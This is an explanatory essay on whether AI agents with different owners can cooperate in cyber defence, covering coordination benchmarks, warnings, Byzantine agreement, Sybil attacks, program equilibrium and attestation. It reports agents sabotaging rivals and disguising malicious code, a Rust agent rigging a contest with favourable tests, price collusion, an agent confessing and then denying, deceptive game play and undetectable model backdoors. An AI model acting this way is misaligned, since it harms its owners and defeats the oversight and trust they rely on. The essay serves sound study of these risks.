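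The models failed to cooperate in different ways. In groups of 80, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the final version, often because they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on files with other agents and got most of its changes accepted. The number of accepted changes is therefore not enough to measure cooperation, because agents can get changes accepted by avoiding each other's files.

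*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in pairs of agents. It gave two agents different features to add to the same program, in 652 tasks based on real open-source software. The features were compatible, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

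The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Messages were often vague or came too late to affect a decision, and agents broke explicit promises about what they would change. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, as Sonnet 5 did in Anthropic's test. But joint containment requires agents to send clear, timely messages and keep their promises. If the hospital's agent promises to isolate a server and then doesn't, the bank may cancel its own precautions too early.

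More capable models don't reliably help each other more, even when a model loses nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model could help one another without any loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models in the study, general ability was almost unrelated to this percentage.

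### Passing on warnings

A useful warning system needs agents that send true warnings, don't spread false ones and can recognise a source that lies. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the first requirement. In the study, 20 researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had email accounts, memory and control of their own machines. One researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the one that had refused warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to find out how their systems were arranged. The two then agreed to be more cautious.

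Nobody had told the agents to exchange warnings, although their owner had just reminded them to deal with their email. The warning came too late to stop the file being moved. The anecdote is promising, but it comes from one organisation, and the agents had the same owner and ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Another agent in the study, running the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, spread a false alarm after a researcher posing as its owner described an invented emergency involving a dangerous man. The agent emailed the accusation to everyone on its mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In a different test, an agent decoded the instructions hidden in a fake system announcement and refused to pass it on. Agents may notice a suspicious file and still believe a plausible story from someone who appears to be in charge.

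Moltbook offers evidence on a larger scale. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents and classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action. Those posts drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. But Manik and Wang identified both the posts and the cautionary replies by keywords such as "run", "should" and "unsafe", so the 18.4% includes much harmless advice. They also couldn't tell whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a warning. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that people write the instructions behind these agents. The replies don't work as a filter, since *Form Without Function* (2026) found leaked access keys and instructions for attacks among ordinary posts.

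Anthropic tested whether agents can identify a liar. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using four sources whose information partly overlapped. One source lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic never told the agent that any source might be unreliable. A careful agent could catch the liar because the false reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

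The sources in that test were simple scripts, but a determined attacker would adapt. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden enemy tries to mislead the other players. Agents playing the hidden enemy won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

Warnings can also become false without anyone lying, as agents summarise and repeat them. This happened in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a group chat and work towards common goals. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how the agents built a website to help people claim benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity politely declined, but the agents recorded the reply in their memories as a sign of interest and eventually told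 other people that Heifer was using the site to check more than 100 million people. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often this happens. It does suggest another reason to attach the original evidence to a warning, since later recipients can then check what the first agent saw.

### Making a decision together

Even honest agents with good information can reach a bad decision if only one of them knows the crucial fact. Suppose four agents know that a package comes from a trusted publisher and has passed its usual checks, but only one knows that it also contacts an unfamiliar server. The group will make a mistake if that agent stays quiet, or if the other three give more weight to what all four know.

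Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind with each model, in groups of four agents, on subjects such as hiring and investment. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better of two options about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the evidence that every member had favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This suggests that owners should have their agents put raw findings in one place before any agent gives an opinion.

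More trusting agents would be more likely to believe a lone witness, but also more likely to believe a liar. Agents in the AI Village made mistakes in both directions during one game. Each day, they secretly rolled a die to determine who would be a saboteur and try to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the public chat and then denied it. Another agent produced the logs, but after repeated denials the group lost confidence in its own records. In another case, a DeepSeek agent mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

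The group also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault. The project's human staff explained the fault the next day, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the removed agent had lied about the fault. A hospital wrongly excluded from a warning network could likewise stay excluded, because the other agents might give its owner's explanation no more weight than any other claim.

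Some groups fail to reach any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none of them cared which one. Agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls or timeouts. Adding a few agents that tried to disrupt the process made agreement even less reliable. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures even when disruptive agents made up less than a third of the group, a condition under which classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists.

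The earlier of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may reach agreement more often. But ordinary software has counted votes reliably for decades, so agents can supply the evidence and votes while a program applies the voting rule.

### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model often make the same choice without discussing it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the fantasy game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, asked to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and many ran into the same problems.

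Agents that all do the same thing at once can overload a shared system. In one case, agents that had to compete for limited computing capacity, with no way to organise a queue, wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A security alert could have a similar effect if thousands of agents responded by checking the same website at the same moment. Agents from different developers should behave less uniformly, as Anthropic also expects, but they may still act alike when they all face the same situation.

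The same tendency can produce collusion. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they sold identical goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers should undercut each other until the price falls to about what the goods cost. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

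### Conflicting orders

Separate owners will sometimes give their agents incompatible instructions. Anthropic simulated this by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents shared one machine and didn't know about one another at first. Each run lasted up to four hours.

Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as somebody else's. Reid and colleagues warn that agents dealing with strangers may be unable to distinguish poor coordination from an attack. The agents in Anthropic's tests failed to make this distinction even though they were identical copies and no attacker was present.

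Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, usually removing the harmful code and explaining the misunderstanding. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict didn't end. Despite their greater capability, agents running the two Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, by which time a hospital might have lost access to its own records.

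Agents that reach a truce may also fail to do what their owners asked. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set. Stopping to ask a person, as agents did in many of the truces, is slower but leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it.

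The experiment gave all three agents extensive control of one machine, but a bank and a hospital would never share a machine. Their agents are more likely to disagree about links between the two organisations, such as whether to keep a supplier's connection open. It is also unknown whether a Mythos 5 agent could reach a truce with another developer's agent, since every truce was between copies of Mythos 5 that reasoned in much the same way.

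### Mixed groups facing a shared danger

Some experiments combine models from different developers, mostly in simple games about cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units (20 per player if shared equally), everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings.

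Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, each of a kind that a company might use to run many agents. The table shows how each model did when playing with copies of itself. Results are averaged over risks of catastrophe from zero to 100%, except in the first column of figures, which covers only the games with no risk, where contributing achieves nothing. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

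| Model | Contribution with no risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Most of the models contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, so its groups narrowly missed the target. Grok 4.20 kept contributing long after its groups had reached the target.

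The researchers then ran 1,500 games that paired the models in every combination. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups with one Qwen player in place of a Gemini player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Adding one Grok player to five Qwen players was usually enough for the group to reach the target. However, most models contributed less as the number of generous Grok players rose. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half its share, when grouped with five Grok players.

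Qwen's missing payment probably wasn't calculated, although it looks like the free riding that economists predict. Qwen skipped the last round as often when the group needed its money as when it didn't. If it had paid its usual 2 units, 92% of the 323 failed mixed games that included it would have succeeded, assuming everyone else had behaved the same. A shared defence can allow for such habits by including spare capacity, for example by assigning two agents to each monitoring shift.

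Because the models behave so differently, results from one combination of models don't carry over to another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different game. The wording of the instructions also affects the results. Huynh and colleagues told players in their standard prompt that the group "must" reach its target, and gave them no goal of their own. When the researchers told players that only their own money mattered, most models contributed far less in games with no risk, but this was tested only with groups of copies of the same model.

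### Agreements that agents can make

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told every agent to maximise its own points, which is closer to what a company would want. They tested six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in every combination, using four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. With nothing to encourage cooperation, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always let the others down.

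The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile. In one, agents played the same partner repeatedly. In another, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. A third let agents delegate their decision to a mediator, a program that acts for them based on how many others have also delegated. In a fourth, agents could sign contracts that impose payments for particular actions. The agents themselves proposed the terms of the mediator or contract and voted on which proposal to use, which makes this one of the closest things to a test of negotiation between model families.

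| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with detailed records | 23% |
| New partners, with simple records | 32% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, apart from some technical differences over the simple records, but in practice reputation worked badly. Agents were less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no record, and giving them more history made things worse. This is a concern for a large warning network, whose members will often deal with unfamiliar organisations. It is less of a concern for organisations in regular contact, such as a bank and a hospital that exchange warnings every week.

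Contracts did best partly because the game enforced them automatically. A real agent can't pay a penalty unless its owner has authorised the money, and a dispute may end up in court. Owners could make enforcement similarly automatic by paying deposits in advance and agreeing what would forfeit them. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, cooperation under contracts, mediators and repeated play rose to 99% or more. These arrangements may therefore become more effective as owners learn which agents do well under them.

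### Defence across owners

Defending against the poisoned package requires agents with different owners, running models from different developers, to protect their networks against the same attacker. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest work on real defence is *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a single operator's defensive agents on live practice networks that include industrial equipment. Fixed rules deal with obvious threats, and a language model connects clues from several machines. With the language model, the system contained attacks that the rules alone could not, but all the clues came from one organisation's logs.

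A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Three teams could each run an agent on a model of their choice, with private logs and instructions, while the organisers planted one poisoned update and one convincing false alarm. The useful measurements would be how long it took to make all three networks safe and how many harmless systems the agents shut down.

Until someone runs such a test, the case for relying on agents is strongest for parallel search, where they already find many flaws and owners can pool the results. Agents can also send useful warnings, but they can't yet reliably judge the warnings they receive, so a hospital's agent should repeat the test on the package before doing anything disruptive or expensive. For joint decisions, the evidence favours collecting the facts in one place and applying a rule that the owners chose beforehand. Conflicting orders should go back to the owners.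 One recent model almost always made peace with its own copies, but only after a period of sabotage, and no one has shown that it can do so with an unfamiliar agent.

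## How can one agent rely on another owner's agent?

The hospital's agent can't always repeat the bank's test. The malicious code may run only on banking systems, or the evidence may be in logs that the bank can't legally share. The agent then has to decide how far to rely on a warning it can't fully check. It needs to know who sent the warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the sender will do what it promises, such as replacing a key that both organisations use. Different techniques address each question, and answering one well helps little with the others.

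### Who sent the warning

A digital signature shows that the sender held a particular key. To connect that key with the bank, the hospital needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from an authority it trusts. The signature should also cover the date and a unique serial number. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine warning and resend it months later, after the publisher had repaired the package, and the signature would still be valid.

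A thief who steals the bank's key can sign anything as the bank. The certificate limits the damage only if someone notices the theft, the authority cancels the certificate, and the hospital's agent checks for cancellations. Standards bodies are developing common schemes for naming and identifying agents, which would make these checks easier but wouldn't show whether a warning is true.

The hospital can also show the code host a signed message to prove what the bank's agent told it. This matters when a dishonest member tells different members different things.

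### Agreement when one member lies

In computer science, a Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different participants. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must all attack or all retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal recipients of an order do the same thing, and that they obey the order if the general who sent it is loyal.

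Suppose the bank, the hospital and the code host share a key. They must all replace it or all keep it, because an organization with a different key loses its connection to the others. The bank's agent sends the order, "replace" or "keep", and the other two agents tell each other what they received. The agents do not sign their messages.

Suppose the bank is honest and sends "replace" to both the hospital and the code host. The code host's agent is compromised and tells the hospital that the bank ordered "keep". The hospital still has to follow the bank's real order, because the bank is honest.

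Suppose instead that the bank's agent is the compromised one. It sends "replace" to the hospital and "keep" to the code host, which truthfully tells the hospital what it received. The hospital has the same two messages as before, so it must again choose "replace". By the same reasoning, the code host must obey the "keep" it received. Two honest members then have different keys, and no other rule can prevent this, because the hospital cannot distinguish the two cases.

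Adding a clinic solves the problem. Each of the three recipients passes on what it received from the bank to the other two, then follows the majority of its three messages.

| Who lies | Hospital's messages | Code host's messages | Clinic's messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | replace, replace, keep | replace, replace, keep | (dishonest) | Both honest recipients replace |
| Bank | replace, replace, keep | replace, replace, keep | replace, replace, keep | All three replace |

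The honest recipients outvote the clinic if it lies. If the bank lies, it can decide what the recipients do, but it can't make them act differently from one another.

In general, n participants can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1, so handling two liars takes seven participants and handling three takes ten. Lamport and colleagues proved this from the case of three participants. If six participants could handle two liars, then three could handle one, with each playing the parts of two of the six. Three can't handle one, so six can't handle two. Approximate agreement is just as hard, so the limit still holds if the members only need to act at roughly the same time.

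Reaching agreement also takes many messages. With the original method, four participants need nine messages to settle one order, while ten participants guarding against three liars need 3,609. Later methods need far fewer.

Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit. The hospital and the code host forward the bank's signed order instead of describing it. If the bank signed "replace" for one and "keep" for the other, both end up with two contradictory orders that only the bank's key could have signed. They then know the bank's agent is faulty, and both apply a fallback the members chose beforehand. If the code host is the liar, it can't forge an order from the bank, so the hospital obeys the real one. Three members can therefore cope with one liar, and larger groups can cope with any number of liars, provided that messages between honest members arrive and that members can tell when a message is missing.

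Agreement still doesn't make a warning true. If the bank's agent misreads a harmless package and signs the same false verdict for everybody, the members will agree on a mistake. Lamport and colleagues describe the same problem in machines. Their method ensures only that every processor uses the same sensor reading, which may be meaningless if the sensor is faulty, so a missile defence system also needs several radars. Similarly, several owners need to test the package separately. To outvote f observers that are wrong or lying, the group needs at least f + 1 that are right, or 2f + 1 altogether.

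The theory assumes that every honest participant follows the method exactly, so it is consistent with the failures to agree that Berdoz and colleagues and others saw among language-model agents. An agent that forgets to forward a message counts as faulty even if nobody has attacked it. Suppose a group of ten includes one attacker and can tolerate two more faults. If each of the other nine agents independently makes an error in 10% of decisions, the group exceeds its limit about 5% of the time. At an error rate of 30%, it does so more than half the time. This is another reason to leave the procedure to ordinary software. Schroeder de Witt points out that researchers don't yet know how much this kind of protection reduces the performance of agents that communicate freely in natural language.

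### One attacker posing as many

All these calculations depend on the number of participants, which an attacker can inflate by joining the network under many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this tactic.

Suppose the hospital's agent removes any program that five other agents report as malicious. An attacker can get a legitimate security tool removed by starting five agents and having each one report it. The same tactic can also defeat the agreement method that works without signatures. Ten owners with one agent each can tolerate three liars. If one of those owners is dishonest and registers five agents, the group has 14 agents but needs 16 to tolerate five liars. With signatures, the honest members could still agree on an order. But each of the five agents can have its own valid key, so signatures can't show that they belong to one owner, and their false reports would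 still look independent.

Douceur considered whether members could detect false identities by themselves. They could require every agent to solve a difficult computing puzzle at the same moment, which limits how many identities one machine can claim. But a participant with 100 times the computing power of the weakest member can still pose as 100 members, and a company with its own data centre probably has more than 100 times the computing power of a small clinic. If members set their puzzles at different times, even a modest machine can solve them one after another under different names.

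Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails in a similar way. If three recommendations are enough for admission, three dishonest agents can admit as many fake ones as they like.

Douceur concluded that, except under unrealistic conditions, only a trusted authority can prevent a Sybil attack, by confirming that each identity belongs to a different participant. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that somebody usually has to check by hand or in person that an applicant isn't already a member, which is slow and expensive in a large network. The information sharing centres that banks and hospitals already use are well placed to make this check because they know their members as organisations. A warning network could then give each organisation one vote, however many agents it runs.

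Warnings from ten genuine organisations may all rest on one test. If the bank's agent publishes a warning and nine others repeat it without examining the package, the hospital has only the bank's test to rely on. Suppose any one test wrongly flags a safe package one time in ten. If three owners repeat a single result, they will all be wrong about a safe package one time in ten, compared with one time in a thousand if each tests it in an unrelated way. The rate may fall somewhere in between if their agents run the same model, because the agents can make the same mistake. A warning should therefore state whether the sender tested the package itself, and how.

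### Reputation

When the hospital can't check a warning, it can look at the sender's record. The record provides some evidence, but less than it may seem to. Even if all 20 of an agent's previous warnings were correct, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. An attacker can also send 20 accurate warnings about minor problems to earn trust before telling one damaging lie.

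A reputation system works by making a sender lose something when it misbehaves, but an owner whose agent can return under a new name loses very little. The network could make newcomers pay a deposit, or their warnings could count for less at first. A deposit of 100 deters a lie that would earn the sender 80, but not one worth 1,000. A deposit also discourages honest clinics with little money. Owners can make the problem worse by creating false identities that praise one another until they all have excellent records.

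An agent may also keep its name while its behaviour changes. If an owner runs 50 copies of a trusted agent under one account with different instructions, or the developer replaces its model, the old record no longer describes how the agent behaves. It makes more sense to attach the record to the owner, who can't easily change names and has money to lose, and to note which model and version produced each warning. Even then, agents might use the records poorly, as they did in *CoopEval*'s games, where names couldn't change.

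### Promises between programs that can read each other

Reputation depends on future dealings, so it does little to protect an agent that relies on a stranger's promise. Suppose the bank and the hospital don't expect to deal with each other again, and each promises to check its own logs for traces of an attack on the other. Checking lowers an owner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other owner's by 3.

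| | Hospital helps | Hospital does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank helps** | 2 each | Bank −1, hospital 3 |
| **Bank does nothing** | Bank 3, hospital −1 | 0 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The bank and the hospital each gain 1 by breaking their promises, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both do nothing.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the result can change if each side hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner can do better by submitting a different one. His example is very simple:

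If the other program is identical to this one, help. Otherwise, do nothing.

If both owners submit this program, both help and each gets 2. If the hospital switches to a program that takes the bank's help and gives none, the two programs are no longer identical, so the bank's program does nothing and the hospital gets 0. No other program would get the hospital more than 0 either, and the same holds for the bank, so both owners keep the original. The bank can rely on the hospital's promise to help without a court or a second meeting, because the bank's program checks the hospital's code before acting.

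Two programs that never help are also in equilibrium, so the owners still have to agree on the pair that help each other. Those two programs must also be identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a programmer can break the arrangement by adding a comment, which the computer ignores. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot and warn that a world of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. Developers who write their software separately would never produce identical code. They could list every program they are willing to accept, but people would have to examine each one in advance and keep the list up to date.

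### Two ways to make the promise less fragile

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that checks how another program will behave rather than whether its code is identical to FairBot's own. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will help it. If it finds one, it helps, and otherwise it does nothing. A program that never helps can't exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that such a program will help.

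Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each will help only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs help". If it had a proof, both FairBots would find the proof and help, which would make the statement true. This conditional can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both help. Both FairBots find that proof and help.

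Two FairBots can cooperate even if they were written in different programming languages, but cooperation depends on the exact rule they follow. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that seems kinder because it helps unless it can prove that the other program won't. Two copies of it refuse to help each other, because the self-fulfilling logic that lets FairBots cooperate now produces refusal. When it meets a FairBot, it helps and gets nothing back. The researchers had a computer check these results, which is reassuring because intuition is unreliable in this subject.

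FairBot has its own weakness, because it rewards programs that help everybody. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would refuse to help one that never helps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of programs that help unconditionally. Owners forming an alliance might not want that, since they have little need to guard against a member, such as a hospital, that helps everyone.

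Searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, suggests running the other program instead. If each program ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish, because each run would start another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by helping straight away with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, it runs the other program to see how that program would act towards it, and does the same.

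When two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, the chain of runs has a 5% chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain helps, and each earlier one copies the response of the next, so both copies always help. Against a program that never helps, Oesterheld's program still helps 5% of the time. The other program earns an average of 0.15 that way, compared with 2 if it helps, so helping is the better strategy.

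Owners wouldn't all have to choose the same repair, because Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate when they meet, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players, which would rule out an agreement between the bank, the hospital and the code host. The paper's own programs do work for larger groups, but to support every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach allows, they need a source of random numbers that they can all read.

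### Language models that read and write such programs

Experts wrote all of these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could take over the work. They gave 12 models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

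The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the programs' names, and 84% of the time after they had replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. The models were evidently following the code's logic, not just guessing from labels. They had more trouble predicting programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, as an attacker would.

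Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds. Before each new round, the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own, and the programs could read each other's code while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it was to their advantage.

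The deceptive agents wrote programs that another language model judged seemed designed to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less in later rounds, when the agents mainly studied the opponent's earlier play and adjusted their programs between rounds.

To see which agents would last, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either honest or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score drove out both the honest and the deceptive ones. Readable code made it possible for honest agents to last, but it didn't reliably eliminate deception. The games had only two players, and each pairing played only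 ten matches.

### Why model weights are harder to trust than code

In those games, the program made every decision. In a real AI agent, most decisions come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. They contain no readable rule such as "replace the key if the bank asks". The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory, its tools and what it has recently read.

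FairBot's method is therefore a poor fit. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld's approach avoids proofs, but the bank would need to run a copy of the hospital's agent. To do that, it would need the hospital's private instructions, perhaps its patient records, and the developer's weights. CliqueBot's test isn't much use either, because two owners who rent the same model still give it different instructions, and a developer's update can make identical copies differ.

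The bank could instead test the hospital's agent from outside, by sending it practice requests and watching the responses. But suppose each owner can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues show that the only stable outcomes, leaving aside random strategies, are then those of the original game, in which nobody helps. Testing allows such a replacement, because an agent may behave perfectly on every practice request and differently on a real one. The tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real requests.

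Access to another agent's weights wouldn't necessarily show whether it can be relied on. Schroeder de Witt cites research on backdoors that inspectors can't detect. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that changes how a model behaves. An agent with a backdoor could pass a million tests if none of them included the phrase.

### What attestation adds

Attestation addresses the replacement problem by providing cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running. As the software loads, a security chip records the software's digital fingerprint and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. The bank can compare the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the record covers the model, its instructions and the surrounding software, the hospital can't show the bank one agent and secretly run another.

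This would also make reputation more useful, because the bank could see when the agent with the good record had changed. It would make false identities more expensive, since each would need its own chip, although an attacker can buy more machines. Douceur adds that keys built into hardware still depend on a trusted agency, in this case whoever issues the keys.

But a fingerprint identifies software without describing its behaviour. If the bank doesn't know how a model will respond to an emergency, confirming which model it is won't help. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction in an email keeps the same fingerprint, since its software hasn't changed. Attestation also doesn't make a warning true, because it can show which program analysed a file, but not that the file came from the package everyone else received.

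A zero-knowledge proof could let the hospital prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. According to Schroeder de Witt, such proofs didn't yet scale to the most advanced models in 2025. Like attestation, they wouldn't show that the answer was good, because a model can correctly compute a bad answer.

Owners can avoid part of the difficulty by having an ordinary program, rather than a model, carry out the promise. The hospital could write a short program that replaces the shared key whenever the bank sends signed evidence and the hospital's own test confirms it. The bank could read this program, check by attestation that it is running, and require that it alone controls the key. The hospital's agent would still investigate the package and write reports, but it couldn't break the promise, even if an attacker took it over. This works for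 promises that a programmer can state exactly, but a promise to "tell us promptly about anything serious" would still depend on the agent's judgement. The hospital can also stop the program at any time by switching off the machine.

Making agents entirely transparent to one another could also help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues studied transparency because they were worried about collusion, including between an AI system and the one meant to supervise it. They simulated populations of eight hand-written programs in which the successful ones spread. When the programs could read all of each other's code, every population ended up cooperating, and cooperation generally fell as they could see less. Two banks' agents could use the same transparency to enforce an agreement on loan rates. Publishing a short program that only replaces keys avoids most of this risk, because it gives the other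 side nothing else to bargain over.

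## When do common standards improve defence?

A program that replaces a key when the bank sends signed evidence must be able to read that evidence. Two owners can agree on a format between themselves, but the work grows quickly as more join. Ten owners make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so they would need 45 translators if every pair used its own format. If they all adopted one format, they would need only ten adapters, one for each owner. An eleventh owner would then need one more adapter, instead of the ten more translators needed with separate formats.

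A common standard would not reduce the work of connecting the bank, the hospital and the code host if they only dealt with each other, because they would need three adapters with it and three pairwise connections without it. The standard helps when the bank's warning has to reach organisations it has never dealt with. Such standards can cover how agents connect, how they show who they are and whom they act for, how they describe an incident, and how owners withdraw an agent's access.

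### Connecting the agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later handed it to an industry foundation. A tool's operator runs a program called a server, which lists what the tool can do and what information each request needs. The agent reads the list and writes its requests to match. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents give one another work. An agent publishes a "card" with its skills and address, and other agents can send it tasks and track the progress of those tasks.

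The bank's agent could use MCP to run the suspicious update in a testing tool, then use Agent2Agent to send the results to the code host's agent and ask it to check the package. The hospital's agent could use MCP to search the hospital's update queue. No owner would have to write special software to work with another owner's agent.

A revision of MCP dated 28 July 2026 changes how servers handle heavy traffic, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Previously, an agent and a server first agreed on which version and features to use, and the server could then open a session. Later requests had to include the session's number and failed if they reached a machine that didn't recognise it. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any available machine can answer. This should help if thousands of agents ask the code host about the same package at once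 and the host has to add machines quickly.

The revision also keeps the core of the protocol small and moves extra functions into optional extensions, each with its own version number. Security companies could develop an extension for warnings without waiting for a new edition of MCP. But two agents can both follow MCP and still have no extension in common. If each of ten owners has a 50% chance of adopting the warning extension, about 11 of the 45 pairs would share it. A defence group would therefore have to specify which extensions its members must support.

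PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival AI companies were writing agent protocols together. Competitors have a clearer reason to do this than to share warnings, because an agent that connects to more services is worth more to customers.

### Names and delegated authority

The hospital's agent has to know that it is dealing with the bank's agent before it takes a warning from the bank seriously. Two related projects use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, for this. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) describes a way for an organisation to list its agents, and the protocols they use, under its own domain. Other agents can search by name or skill, or read through the organisation's list. Digital signatures protect the entries against tampering.

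The Agent Name Service adds stronger checks (It's FOSS, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*). The bank proves that it controls its domain, then receives certificates for its agent, and the registration goes into a public log. When the warning arrives, the hospital's agent can check that the sender's registration exists and hasn't been revoked, and that the sender holds the matching key.

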